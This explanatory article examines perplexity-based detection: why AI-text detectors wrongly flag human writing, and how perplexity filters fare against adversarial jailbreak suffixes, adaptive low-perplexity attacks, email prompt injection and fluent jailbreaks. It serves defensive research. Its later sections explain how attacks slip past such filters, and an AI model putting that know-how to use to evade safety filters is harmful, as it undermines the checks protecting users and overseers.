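Paraphrasing, looser sampling and fine-tuning help machine text pass as human, but detectors also make the opposite mistake and flag human writing. Software that alters a text can cause this, as the tests with hidden characters showed, but a detector that looks for low perplexity will also flag unaltered human prose if it is predictable enough. Jailbreak filters, which look for high perplexity, make a similar mistake when a harmless prompt happens to look strange.

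### Why some human prose is predictable

A small vocabulary lowers perplexity because language models assign higher probabilities to common words. Suppose two students each write 200 tokens on the same topic without using a machine, and several different words would work at 40 of the positions. At those positions, one student picks words with a probability of about 0.1, and the other picks rarer words with a probability of about 0.01. The first student's average surprisal is lower by 0.46 nats, so if the second essay has a perplexity of 32, the first has one of about 20.

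Convention also lowers perplexity. Scientific abstracts, cover letters and legal notices follow set patterns, so a model trained on thousands of them predicts the next phrase well.

The extreme case is a text that the scoring model has memorised. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and three scored below its threshold of 0.901, which classed them as machine-written: the US Constitution (0.76), the "I have a dream" speech (0.81) and a passage from the *Cosmos* series (0.85). The Constitution had a perplexity of about 2. Memorised text resembles the output of greedy decoding, because nearly every word is the one the model rates most probable. The baseline in Binoculars can't fully correct for this, because it estimates the surprisal of words drawn at random from a model's predictions, and some of those would differ from the words in the text.

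The baseline does help in milder cases. Bob Dylan's *Blowin' in the Wind* had a perplexity of about 3, compared with 27 for a song he never released. A plain perplexity threshold would probably have flagged the famous song, but Binoculars rated both as human. Hans and colleagues argue that flagging memorised text is consistent with the method, because a language model could well have produced it. Flagging such text might be useful for catching plagiarism, but not for removing machine text from a training set.

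Ordinary authors may face the same problem once their work is published. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains that text from a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model. This could explain why one detector flagged a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. However, nobody has shown that the book was in the relevant training data.

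### Essays by non-native English writers

The best-known evidence of harm from these errors comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They collected 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. In March 2023, they ran both sets through seven public detectors, including GPTZero and Originality.ai. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

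To test whether vocabulary was responsible, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average share of essays flagged as AI-written fell from 61.22% to 11.77%. They also had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the average share flagged rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

The TOEFL experiment is the more convincing of the two. ChatGPT had rewritten the simplified American essays, so some of the new flags may have been correct. That objection doesn't apply to the TOEFL essays, which the detectors flagged less often after ChatGPT rewrote them. A writer whose own work is wrongly flagged could therefore avoid the flag by having AI rewrite it.

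The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence about language background, because the writers also differed in age and task and the samples were small. Liang and colleagues therefore measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline and author response period came before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after adjusting for the papers' review scores. The difference was statistically significant, but only modestly (p ≈ 0.03).

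Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, and the study didn't test methods that compare a text with a baseline. Hans and colleagues tested one such method, Binoculars, a year later on essays from a website where learners of English ask for help with their writing. It classified 99.67% of the essays correctly, wrongly flagging about one in 300. The result was the same for versions with corrected grammar. Binoculars probably flags so few of these essays because simple prose makes both the writer's next word and a machine's next word easier to predict, so both parts of its ratio fall together.

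This result limits the 2023 finding to certain detectors but doesn't overturn it. Hans and colleagues used different essays and tested the effect of correcting grammar, not of enriching vocabulary. Still, their result shows that a detector can use token probabilities without flagging most non-native writers.

### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided comparing different groups of people. They obtained 135,389 documents by non-native writers from Wordvice, an English editing company that employs one of the three authors, together with the versions that its native-speaker editors had revised. The author and content are the same in both versions, and only the wording differs. For documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have played a part, these are the percentages that six of the 13 detectors flagged:

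| Detector | Original | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| RADAR (trained) | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| MAGE (trained) | 16.7 | 7.6 |

The absolute rates should be interpreted cautiously. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For a raw average of log-probabilities, the meaning of 0.5 depends entirely on the conversion, so a rate near 100% may reflect the threshold more than the writing. The study also included no machine text, so Binoculars' near-zero rate doesn't show whether it can detect such text, since a detector that never flagged anything would do equally well.

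The changes between the columns are more informative. Editing by native speakers made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag a document, which seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment, where more native-sounding vocabulary had the opposite effect. The two results are compatible if non-native writers' narrower vocabulary makes their text more predictable while their grammatical errors make it less so. Professional editors mostly remove errors and awkward phrasing, which can lower perplexity, whereas ChatGPT's rarer words raised it. Park and colleagues likewise suggest that editing makes text more predictable, though they didn't measure perplexity directly. The effect was small in most documents, since the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes.

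### Human text lightly edited by AI

Many people now use a language model instead of a human editor to correct their writing. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, took 300 human texts written before language models became widespread, including blogs, emails, news and speeches, and had five models polish them to varying degrees. They discarded versions whose meaning had drifted and ran the remaining texts, about 14,700, through 12 detectors.

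GLTR flagged 6.83% of the original texts, 40.87% after GPT-4o was told to make extremely minor changes, and 26.85% after it was told to change only 1% of the words. Small edits may have a large effect because they often fix the most surprising tokens. In a 100-token text with an average surprisal of 3.0, correcting two typing errors could reduce the surprisal at each from 12 to 2. This would lower the average to 2.8 and the perplexity from 20 to 16. In one of the study's examples, the edits to a blog post mostly corrected capital letters and punctuation, which fits this explanation.

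Trained detectors also flagged many lightly edited texts. When Llama-2-7B, an old and small model, was asked to make extremely minor edits, Pangram flagged 42.56% of the resulting texts and GPTZero flagged 64.71%. These figures are less alarming for two reasons. First, Saha and Feizi chose the threshold for each detector that gave the best accuracy on their own sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, this was 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero, so a text with a very low score could count as machine-written. Second, the models often changed more than they were asked to. GPT-4o's "extremely minor" edits changed the set of words in a text by about 20% on average, and only 196 of Llama-2's 300 versions stayed close enough to the original meaning to be included.

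The detectors' flags often bore little relation to how much AI had edited the text, which is stronger evidence against them. A large RoBERTa classifier flagged 47.69% of texts with minor polishing and 51.98% with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.07% of texts when the models were told to change 1% of the words, and 9.59% when they were told to change 75%. A teacher can't use these detectors to determine whether a student used AI to fix commas or to rewrite the essay.

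Formality alone doesn't explain the results. After extremely minor edits, detectors flagged speeches most often, at 33% to 56% depending on the model that did the editing, and scientific abstracts least often, at 16% to 31%.

### Training a detector on the difficult cases

A trained detector can learn that some predictable text is human-written, because its developers can train it on formal or simple human texts labeled as such. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram is a neural classifier that does not use perplexity, and its makers reduce false alarms through hard-negative mining. This generally means finding human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI output and training it further on them.

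Jabarian and Imas reported the most favourable independent results for this approach in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, first released in August 2025. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output. The human texts were 1,992 pre-2020 passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set.

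Pangram made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages. On short ones, its error rates generally stayed below 1%, according to the news site The Decoder, though it missed 2% of Gemini's restaurant reviews. GPTZero and Originality.ai kept false positives at or below 1% on longer texts but did worse on short ones. The RoBERTa classifier wrongly flagged about 30% to 78% of human texts, according to *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary from BFI, the institute that published the study. For news, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.5 with all four models.

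All three commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the authors' business school, though Pangram still did fairly well. Pangram's accuracy also held up when Jabarian and Imas ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites text to avoid detection. GPTZero missed about half or more of these rewritten texts in most genres.

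Jabarian and Imas also evaluated detectors under a policy cap, which is a limit an institution sets on the rate of false accusations. The measure works like the detection rate at 1% false positives, except that the institution chooses the limit. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI-written text.

Pangram could do so because, in almost every genre, its average score for machine text was 0.9 to 1 higher than its average for human text. The threshold could therefore rise a long way before many machine texts fell below it. Originality.ai ranked texts nearly as well, but the gap between its averages was as small as 0.417 for some text by Claude Opus 4. GPTZero's averages were about as far apart as Pangram's, but its AUROC dropped to 0.96 on some short reviews. This means some machine reviews scored no higher than some human ones, so no threshold could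 separate the two groups completely.

The test was too small to confirm a rate of 0.5% in every genre. With 100 restaurant reviews, one error gives a rate of 1%, and even zero errors would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The thresholds also came from the same passages that Jabarian and Imas used to measure performance, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is. The human passages came from public datasets, so a detector's developers could have trained on some of them.

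A later test by Epoch AI gave similar results for human text. It used detector versions from June 2026 and 495 pre-ChatGPT passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. All three caught nearly everything that recent models wrote from a short, plain request. When the models had five samples of an author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, and each missed about a quarter or more of the scientific passages.

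### Academic abstracts

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts, a genre where a perplexity detector might be expected to do badly. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Among the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash refine each abstract. These are the percentages flagged in the recent group:

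| Field | Pangram, original | GPTZero, original | Pangram, refined | GPTZero, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1 | 1.1 | 73.7 | 46.3 |
| Computer science | 9.6 | 6.0 | 69.9 | 36.1 |
| Political science | 24.1 | 15.2 | 86.1 | 54.4 |
| Theology | 26.6 | 15.2 | 92.4 | 58.2 |

Karr and colleagues do not count the flags on original abstracts as errors, because nobody knows how many of the recent authors used AI. They interpret the differences between fields as a sign that the detectors perform unevenly. They also found that high scores correlated with long words and academic vocabulary, but that analysis mixed originals with AI rewrites. If the detectors simply mistook the prose of political science or theology for machine writing, they should have flagged some of the 152 older abstracts in those fields, but they flagged none. AI use probably accounts for many of the recent flags,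 although human style may also have changed since 2015.

Karr and colleagues describe the refined abstracts as a stand-in for the kind of help that many institutions allow, and they conclude that honest users run a higher risk of punishment than cheats. They point out that a commercial rewriting tool, Undetectable AI, hid more than 96% of the AI-written and AI-refined abstracts from both detectors. Pangram did much worse here than against StealthGPT, so a detector's resistance to one such tool is little evidence that it will resist another. However, Gemini was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. The detectors were right that a model had supplied much of the wording, but their results don't show whether that broke a rule.

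A stricter threshold would not have solved this. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of refined abstracts that Pangram flagged from 85.1% to 79.8%. Pangram's high and low scores are far apart, which let it meet a strict cap but also means it rarely gives an intermediate score to text of mixed origin.

Less carefully trained classifiers can misclassify abstracts written entirely by people. In October 2026, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reported that a RoBERTa classifier trained on the M4 collection flagged 76.3% of human abstracts from a scientific preprint server at its default threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed these false alarms but reduced the share of machine texts caught from 98.5% to 1.2%. The study concluded that the classifier had mistaken formal writing for machine writing.

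That conclusion may be too strong. The study also reports a perfect AUROC of 1.000 for the classifier on scientific abstracts, so some threshold between 0.5 and 0.9999 should have separated the human abstracts from the machine ones. If so, the errors came from a default threshold that was badly wrong for this genre, and the study does recommend setting a separate threshold for each kind of text. Researchers would still have their abstracts wrongly flagged wherever the default was used. The result concerns one classifier, tested mainly on text from Bloomz, an old open model, so it does not contradict the better results for Pangram.

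Training also ties a detector to the models that supplied its examples. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) makes this argument. The study used 30,925 human abstracts to set each detector's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate. This limits false alarms on similar human writing, but it can't guarantee that the detector will recognise a new model's style.

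### How editors use the scores

NPR reported at the end of October 2026 that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had identified it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. The client told NPR that she chose another writer for experience and fit, and that the detector results were not the deciding factor. McGraw believes she lost the job because of them. She now avoids certain words and constructions, no longer uses em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that her writing will look human.

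Detectors can share the same weakness, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the 2023 test on TOEFL essays, seven detectors had an average false-positive rate of 61%. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay at most 3% of the time, but they did so 20% of the time.

Neil Clarke edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 that number had doubled, and so many of the stories were AI-written that he had to close submissions temporarily. He does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He advises editors to reject suspect submissions without accusing the writers.

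The same detector would work differently for these two readers. Suppose it flags 0.5% of human texts and catches all machine texts. If half of 2,200 monthly submissions are machine-written, it would flag 1,100 machine stories and five or six human ones, so over 99% of its flags would be correct. If only one in 100 professional applicants submits AI text, about a third of its flags would be wrong. Rejecting a story also does less damage than accusing its author in public. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, said in May that detectors had created "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts".

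### What changed without perplexity

The best commercial detectors have largely stopped flagging predictable prose by established writers and academics, but dropping perplexity can't fully explain this. Epoch AI says that GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies within a text, yet GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai, a trained classifier, flagged 19. The open RoBERTa classifiers, also trained, flagged human writing at some of the highest rates in any of these tests. Training texts and thresholds seem to matter at least as much as the choice between a formula and a classifier.

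Results from trained detectors are also harder to check. Anyone with the same scoring model can recompute a text's perplexity, and GLTR showed its users which words were predictable. A commercial classifier's workings are private, and its maker can change it without notice, so a writer may be unable to find out why it flagged a text or to reproduce the result later. McGraw removes her em dashes, but she can only guess whether this helps. Callison-Burch told NPR that detectors use patterns across a whole piece, so a single habit does not determine the result.

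It is also unclear whether the new detectors are fair to non-native writers. Park and colleagues tested no commercial detectors, Karr and colleagues did not examine multilingual writers as a group, and Epoch AI chose well-known authors. A student who writes simple English, or who uses AI to translate an essay, could still be flagged more often than the near-zero rates in those tests suggest.

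## Perplexity filters against nonsense suffixes

Perplexity filters work best against the adversarial suffixes of 2023, which were strings of word fragments, symbols and stray punctuation at the end of a harmful request. A scoring model assigns such a string almost as much surprisal as it assigns random tokens. GPT-2, the scoring model in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Tokens drawn from it uniformly at random would have an expected surprisal of at least ln 50,257, or 10.8, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 50,000. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the perplexity of the suffixes alone at about 25,000. Ordinary English passages in its sample mostly scored between 10 and 90.

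### Perplexity and length together

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 attack prompts for 67 harmful requests and used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of each whole prompt. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. A small group scored below 18, but those prompts still contained the placeholder text that the suffix search starts from, and they didn't work as attacks. All the others scored above 200. The target model, Vicuna-7B, is long out of date, but a string's perplexity depends on the scoring model, not the target.

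For comparison, they collected about 175,000 harmless prompts, including chat messages, reading-comprehension passages, general instructions and requests about Python code. Some of these, many of them very short, scored ten times as high as the attacks. A model has little context for the opening words of any text, so their surprisal tends to be high, and a short message has few later words to bring the average down. If the tokens of a short message have surprisals of 9, 8, 6 and 5, the average is 7 and the perplexity is about 1,100. The calculation gave no value for some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue".

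Alon and Kamfonas found that the best single perplexity threshold was about 1,000, as measured by F2, a variant of the F1 score that penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms. The threshold scored 91.6% when human-written jailbreaks were excluded. If it caught about 94% of the attack strings, as the overall figures suggest, that score implies that about one flag in six was false, or about three false alarms per 1,000 harmless prompts. If attacks made up only 0.1% of prompts, instead of about 1.5% as in the test, about three-quarters of the flags would be false.

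They then trained a second classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test and raised F2 to 99.1%, which implies almost no false alarms among about 26,000 harmless prompts. Length helps because an attack prompt contains a complete request and a long suffix, while many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were very short.

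The same classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test, whose perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a later test on readable jailbreaks, likewise concludes that a perplexity detector "does its job against the attack class it was built for" but doesn't help against readable attacks.

### How much of the pattern is arithmetic

When Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against length on logarithmic scales, the attack prompts fell along a line, with longer prompts having lower perplexity. The LessWrong post's author asked whether that line reflects something about the attacks or only the way perplexity averages over tokens. The author first repeated the original calculations and matched the published values for the human-written jailbreaks to within 0.2%.

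The post then treats each attack prompt as a request $r$ of $t_r$ tokens followed by a suffix $s$ of $t_s$ tokens. If the request has little effect on the probabilities of the suffix tokens, the perplexity of the whole is approximately

$$\mathrm{PPL}(r+s) \approx \exp\left(\frac{t_r \ln \mathrm{PPL}(r) + t_s \ln \mathrm{PPL}(s)}{t_r + t_s}\right)$$

The author simulated prompts with requests of about 14.5 tokens at a perplexity of 10 and suffixes of about 28 tokens at a perplexity of 25,000. The simulated points lay almost exactly on top of the real ones. The author admits that the assumption about the request is a big one, and a model with several adjustable values can fit a simple cloud of points fairly easily. Averaging is therefore enough to explain the line, though there may be other explanations.

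By this formula, an average attack prompt has a perplexity of about 1,700. The figure falls to about 55 when the same suffix follows a 100-token request, and to about 12 when it follows a 1,000-token request, barely above the request's own perplexity of 10. The post reports the same effect in a collection of real attack prompts up to almost 2,000 tokens long. As the length approached 1,000 tokens, prompts with a suffix became hard to distinguish from prompts without one.

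This casts some doubt on the classifier that used perplexity and length. It may have learned the typical length of requests in one collection and of suffixes from one search method. If so, it could fail when the same kind of suffix follows a longer request. Alon and Kamfonas tested it only on prompts from the source that supplied its training examples.

The post suggests looking at individual tokens instead. Its measure takes the surprisal $I$ of a token, subtracts the entropy $H$ of the model's predictions at that position, and divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size $|V|$:

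$$S_2 = \frac{I - H}{\ln |V|}$$

In ordinary text, surprisal tends to be high where the entropy of the model's prediction is high, so the two roughly cancel and scores are near zero. Tokens in a suffix often have very high surprisal even where the entropy is fairly low, and many score between 0.5 and 1. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a token with a surprisal of 9 at a position with an entropy of 3 scores 0.55.

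The difference is the same as in Fast-DetectGPT but with the sign reversed, so high values mark text that is more surprising than expected. The post compares the range of values in requests and suffixes but reports no detection rates, so whether the difference works better than plain surprisal as a filter remains untested.

### Windowed perplexity

Windowed perplexity also avoids the dilution. It computes perplexity over short stretches of the prompt and uses the highest value as the score. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 3 and a 10-token suffix with an average of 9. The average for the whole prompt is 3.6, so its perplexity is about 37, compared with 20 for the ordinary part alone. Plenty of harmless prompts score 37. But the window that contains only the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100, however long the rest of the prompt is.

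The result depends on where the windows fall. If they don't overlap, a suffix can be split between two of them. With five suffix tokens in each, both windows average a surprisal of 6, and the highest perplexity drops from 8,100 to about 400. Overlapping windows would avoid this but require a few more calculations.

Long prompts also have more windows, so they have more chances of a false alarm. If every harmless 10-token window had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would block 0.5% of 50-token prompts and about 9.5% of 1,000-token prompts. A threshold that works well for short questions may be too strict for someone who pastes in a report.

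Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, do without a fixed window. Their method gives each token a label $c_i$, which is 1 for adversarial and 0 for ordinary, and chooses the labels that minimise

$$\sum_i -\left[(1-c_i)\ln p_{0,i} + c_i \ln p_{1,i}\right] + \lambda \sum_i |c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu \sum_i c_i$$

Here $p_{0,i}$ is the scoring model's probability for the token, and $p_{1,i}$ is a small probability that is the same for every token. The $\lambda$ term penalizes each change of label, and the $\mu$ term penalizes each token labelled adversarial.

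The penalty for changing labels keeps the method from flagging isolated rare words. Suppose the fixed probability corresponds to a surprisal of 5, each label change adds a penalty of 10, and $\mu$ is zero. Labelling one token with a surprisal of 12 as adversarial lowers the objective by 7 but requires two label changes, which add 20, so the method does not flag it. Labelling a run of ten tokens with surprisals of 9 lowers the objective by 40, which is more than the 20 added by the two changes, so the method flags the run. The method therefore finds the start and end of a strange passage whatever its length, and it needs only one run of a small model such as GPT-2.

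### When the attack also aims for low perplexity

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a plain and a windowed filter on five small open models, using each model to compute the perplexity of its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so all of those requests passed by design. The filters were meant to catch the suffix, leaving the model's safety training to handle the request itself.

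Both filters blocked nearly all unmodified attacks. The windowed filter caught every attack prompt on all five models, and the plain filter let through 1% on one model and none on the other four. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 70% to 96% of the time on three of the models and seldom worked on the other two.

Jain and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, in which the search for a suffix also aimed for low perplexity. Almost all of the resulting prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The prompts also succeeded only about as often as the same harmful requests with no suffix. The search had to make the same few tokens both effective and predictable, which the methods of 2023 could rarely do.

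This result was weaker for shorter suffixes. The best of them succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 32% for suffixes of the usual length, and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 17%. If passing and succeeding were independent, about one attempt in six would have done both. The windowed filter made adaptive attacks much less reliable but did not stop them.

Jain and colleagues warned that text optimisers might not stay weak. Newer search methods now produce readable suffixes. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.46 for whole-prompt perplexity on a mixture of mostly such attacks. They deliberately chose harmless prompts with similar perplexities, so the figure describes a hard case, not ordinary traffic.

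### Harmless prompts that score high

Jain and colleagues also ran both filters on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. These are the percentages of harmless prompts that the filters blocked:

| Scoring model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Falcon | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Guanaco | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| ChatGLM | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| MPT | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Average | 6.3 | 8.9 |

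They considered it untenable for a filter that refuses to answer flagged prompts to block about one harmless request in ten. They suggested sending flagged prompts to a further defence instead, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

The false-alarm rate is about 20 to 30 times as high as the estimate for Alon and Kamfonas's plain threshold, probably in large part because of the choice of threshold. The requests in AdvBench are short, plain English sentences, so a threshold set at the highest perplexity among them is still low. Unmodified suffixes have such high perplexity that a much higher threshold would also have caught most of them. The low threshold helps mainly against attacks designed to have low perplexity, so many of the false alarms come from guarding against those attacks.

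A commercial filter designed only for nonsense strings has a far lower false-alarm rate. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for part of its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a check that scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately with a large version of GPT-2. The check caught 49 of 50 attack prompts and flagged 0.04% of harmless ones. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so the detection rate isn't an independent result. The false-alarm rate is more informative, but NVIDIA intends the check only for English and warns of significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code.

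Other researchers name similar kinds of input. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity for short messages that contained non-English words, mathematical expressions, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* adds web addresses, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues mention multilingual and noisy text.

A better scoring model would lower the perplexity of only some of these inputs. Training it on more text in less common languages, or on more code and mathematical notation, would make such input more predictable. But a random identifier in a web address or an error log is unpredictable to any model.

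An average false-positive rate can also hide differences between users. Someone who asks for recipes in English may never trigger the filter, while a programmer who pastes error logs or a person who writes in Yoruba could trigger it repeatedly. These errors would barely show up in a test set of mostly English questions.

Perplexity is difficult to extend to other jailbreaks, as NVIDIA's second check shows. The check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which come from long, predictable prompts rather than nonsense suffixes. It catches 31.19% of a mixed collection of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of prompts labelled harmless. Some of those flagged prompts turned out to be mislabelled, and many others resembled the standing instructions developers give a model.

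Running a separate scoring model also takes time, most of which a filter can avoid by reusing the answering model's probabilities. In NVIDIA's tests, the checks in the recommended set-up took an average of 115 milliseconds with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one.

### A later test on email attacks

The near-perfect results of 2023 came from tests on suffixes attached to a user's own request. The Gemini study tested a perplexity filter against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, in this case an email. One of the three attack methods produced nonsense tokens, and the other two produced readable text. At the thresholds used, the filter flagged at most 1% of harmless emails.

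The filter caught 75% of the nonsense attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 69% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught 90% of the strings that the researchers built against Gemma 2, an open model, and then used on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable attacks. Windows of 20 tokens gave the best balance of detections and false alarms. The detection rates were lower than in 2023, possibly because the attacks mix plain instructions with the gibberish, as the study's example does, which would lower the average perplexity within a window.

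The perplexity filter did worse in separate tests on Gemini 2.0, where the nonsense attack succeeded 97.8% of the time even though nobody had adapted it to the filter. The two findings may be compatible. For Gemini 1.5, the study defines attack success as the rate for the most successful string. If it does the same here, one string that the filter misses is enough to produce a high figure. A filter that catches 75% of strings has about a 6% chance of catching all of ten independent ones. Detection rates per string therefore overstate the protection against an attacker who can keep trying, unless someone acts on the flags from failed attempts.

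### What a fluency limit costs the attacker

A filter that attackers can sometimes evade may still be worth running if it makes working attacks rarer and increases the computation needed to find them. Jain and colleagues argue that computing power is the main practical limit on this kind of attack. The standard attack of 2023 used 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimate that it takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than similar attacks on image classifiers. Alon and Kamfonas needed 50 hours on a high-end graphics processor for their 67 requests, or about 45 minutes each.

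The best evidence for this view comes from *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025). Published attacks differ widely in prompt fluency and in how much computing they need, so their reported success rates are hard to compare. Boreiko and colleagues adapted popular attacks to a common perplexity limit and then compared them on equal terms.

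They measured perplexity with an N-gram model, which estimates the probability of a token from how often it follows the few tokens before it in a large collection of text. In the simplest useful version, the bigram model, only one preceding token counts:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(x_{i-1}\,x_i)}{\mathrm{count}(x_{i-1})}$$

If "purple" occurs a million times in the collection and "York" follows it twice, the probability is 0.000002 and the surprisal is 13.1. The collection in this study had a trillion tokens. A model based on these counts predicts text much worse than a neural network, but its scores don't depend on the choice of language model. Anyone can also look up which pair of tokens made a prompt score high.

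Under the common limit, attacks on modern safety-tuned models succeeded less often than earlier studies had reported. Therefore, some of the earlier success probably depended on text that even a crude filter would reject. This supports keeping a perplexity filter as one layer of a defence, since it limits which strings an attacker can use.

However, optimised attacks remained effective even when the limit ruled out their strangest strings. Attacks that search token by token still did significantly better than attacks in which a language model writes the prompt, even though a language model's prose should stay within the limit more easily. Fluency alone evidently doesn't make a jailbreak effective.

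Boreiko and colleagues also found that the successful attacks relied on rare pairs of tokens. Some of these pairs never occur in real text, while others are typical of Reddit posts or program code. Pairs that never occur in real text are easy to block because ordinary users have little need for them, but the others are much harder to block because programmers and people who write informally use them in harmless prompts. A threshold loose enough to allow these prompts also leaves attackers some room to search for suffixes, and tightening it to prevent that blocks more of the harmless prompts.

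## Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

A jailbreak written in ordinary language contains no strange text for a perplexity filter to find. Its author may put a harmful request inside a story, ask the model to play a character with no scruples, or spread the request over several messages. Perplexity measures only how predictable the words are, so it can't show whether the request is harmful.

Suppose two 60-token requests for instructions differ only in the noun that names the product, which is harmless in one and dangerous in the other. If the harmless noun has a surprisal of 6 and the dangerous one 8, the average surprisals differ by 0.03 and the perplexities by about 3%. Ordinary prompts differ from one another by far more than that, and the name of a rare but harmless product could easily have a surprisal of 8 too.

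*Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit of jailbreak defences by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, defines these jailbreaks as prompts that have perplexity in the range of ordinary text and no short part whose removal would make them harmless. Windowed perplexity can find a nonsense suffix in a long prompt, but it has no advantage here because every window contains ordinary prose.

Some fluent jailbreaks may even be unusually predictable. People repost prompts that work, so a popular jailbreak may appear many times in a scoring model's training data, as the US Constitution does. The jailbreak could then have lower perplexity than a newly written harmless question.

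### Jailbreaks in real conversations

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) looked for such differences in real chatbot use. They collected 2.2 million conversations, some from general users and some from communities that test chatbots' limits, and analysed a sample of about 104,000. They measured the complexity of the users' messages in 12 ways, including average surprisal under Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. They then compared successful jailbreaks, failed ones and normal conversations.

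They expressed each difference as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random value from one group is higher than one from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. This converts directly into AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \delta}{2}$$

Every delta for surprisal was below the 0.15 that Creo and colleagues treat as negligible, so a detector using surprisal would have an AUROC between about 0.43 and 0.57. Length differed more than any other measure. Successful jailbreaks tended to be longer, with a delta of 0.20, which gives an AUROC of only 0.60.

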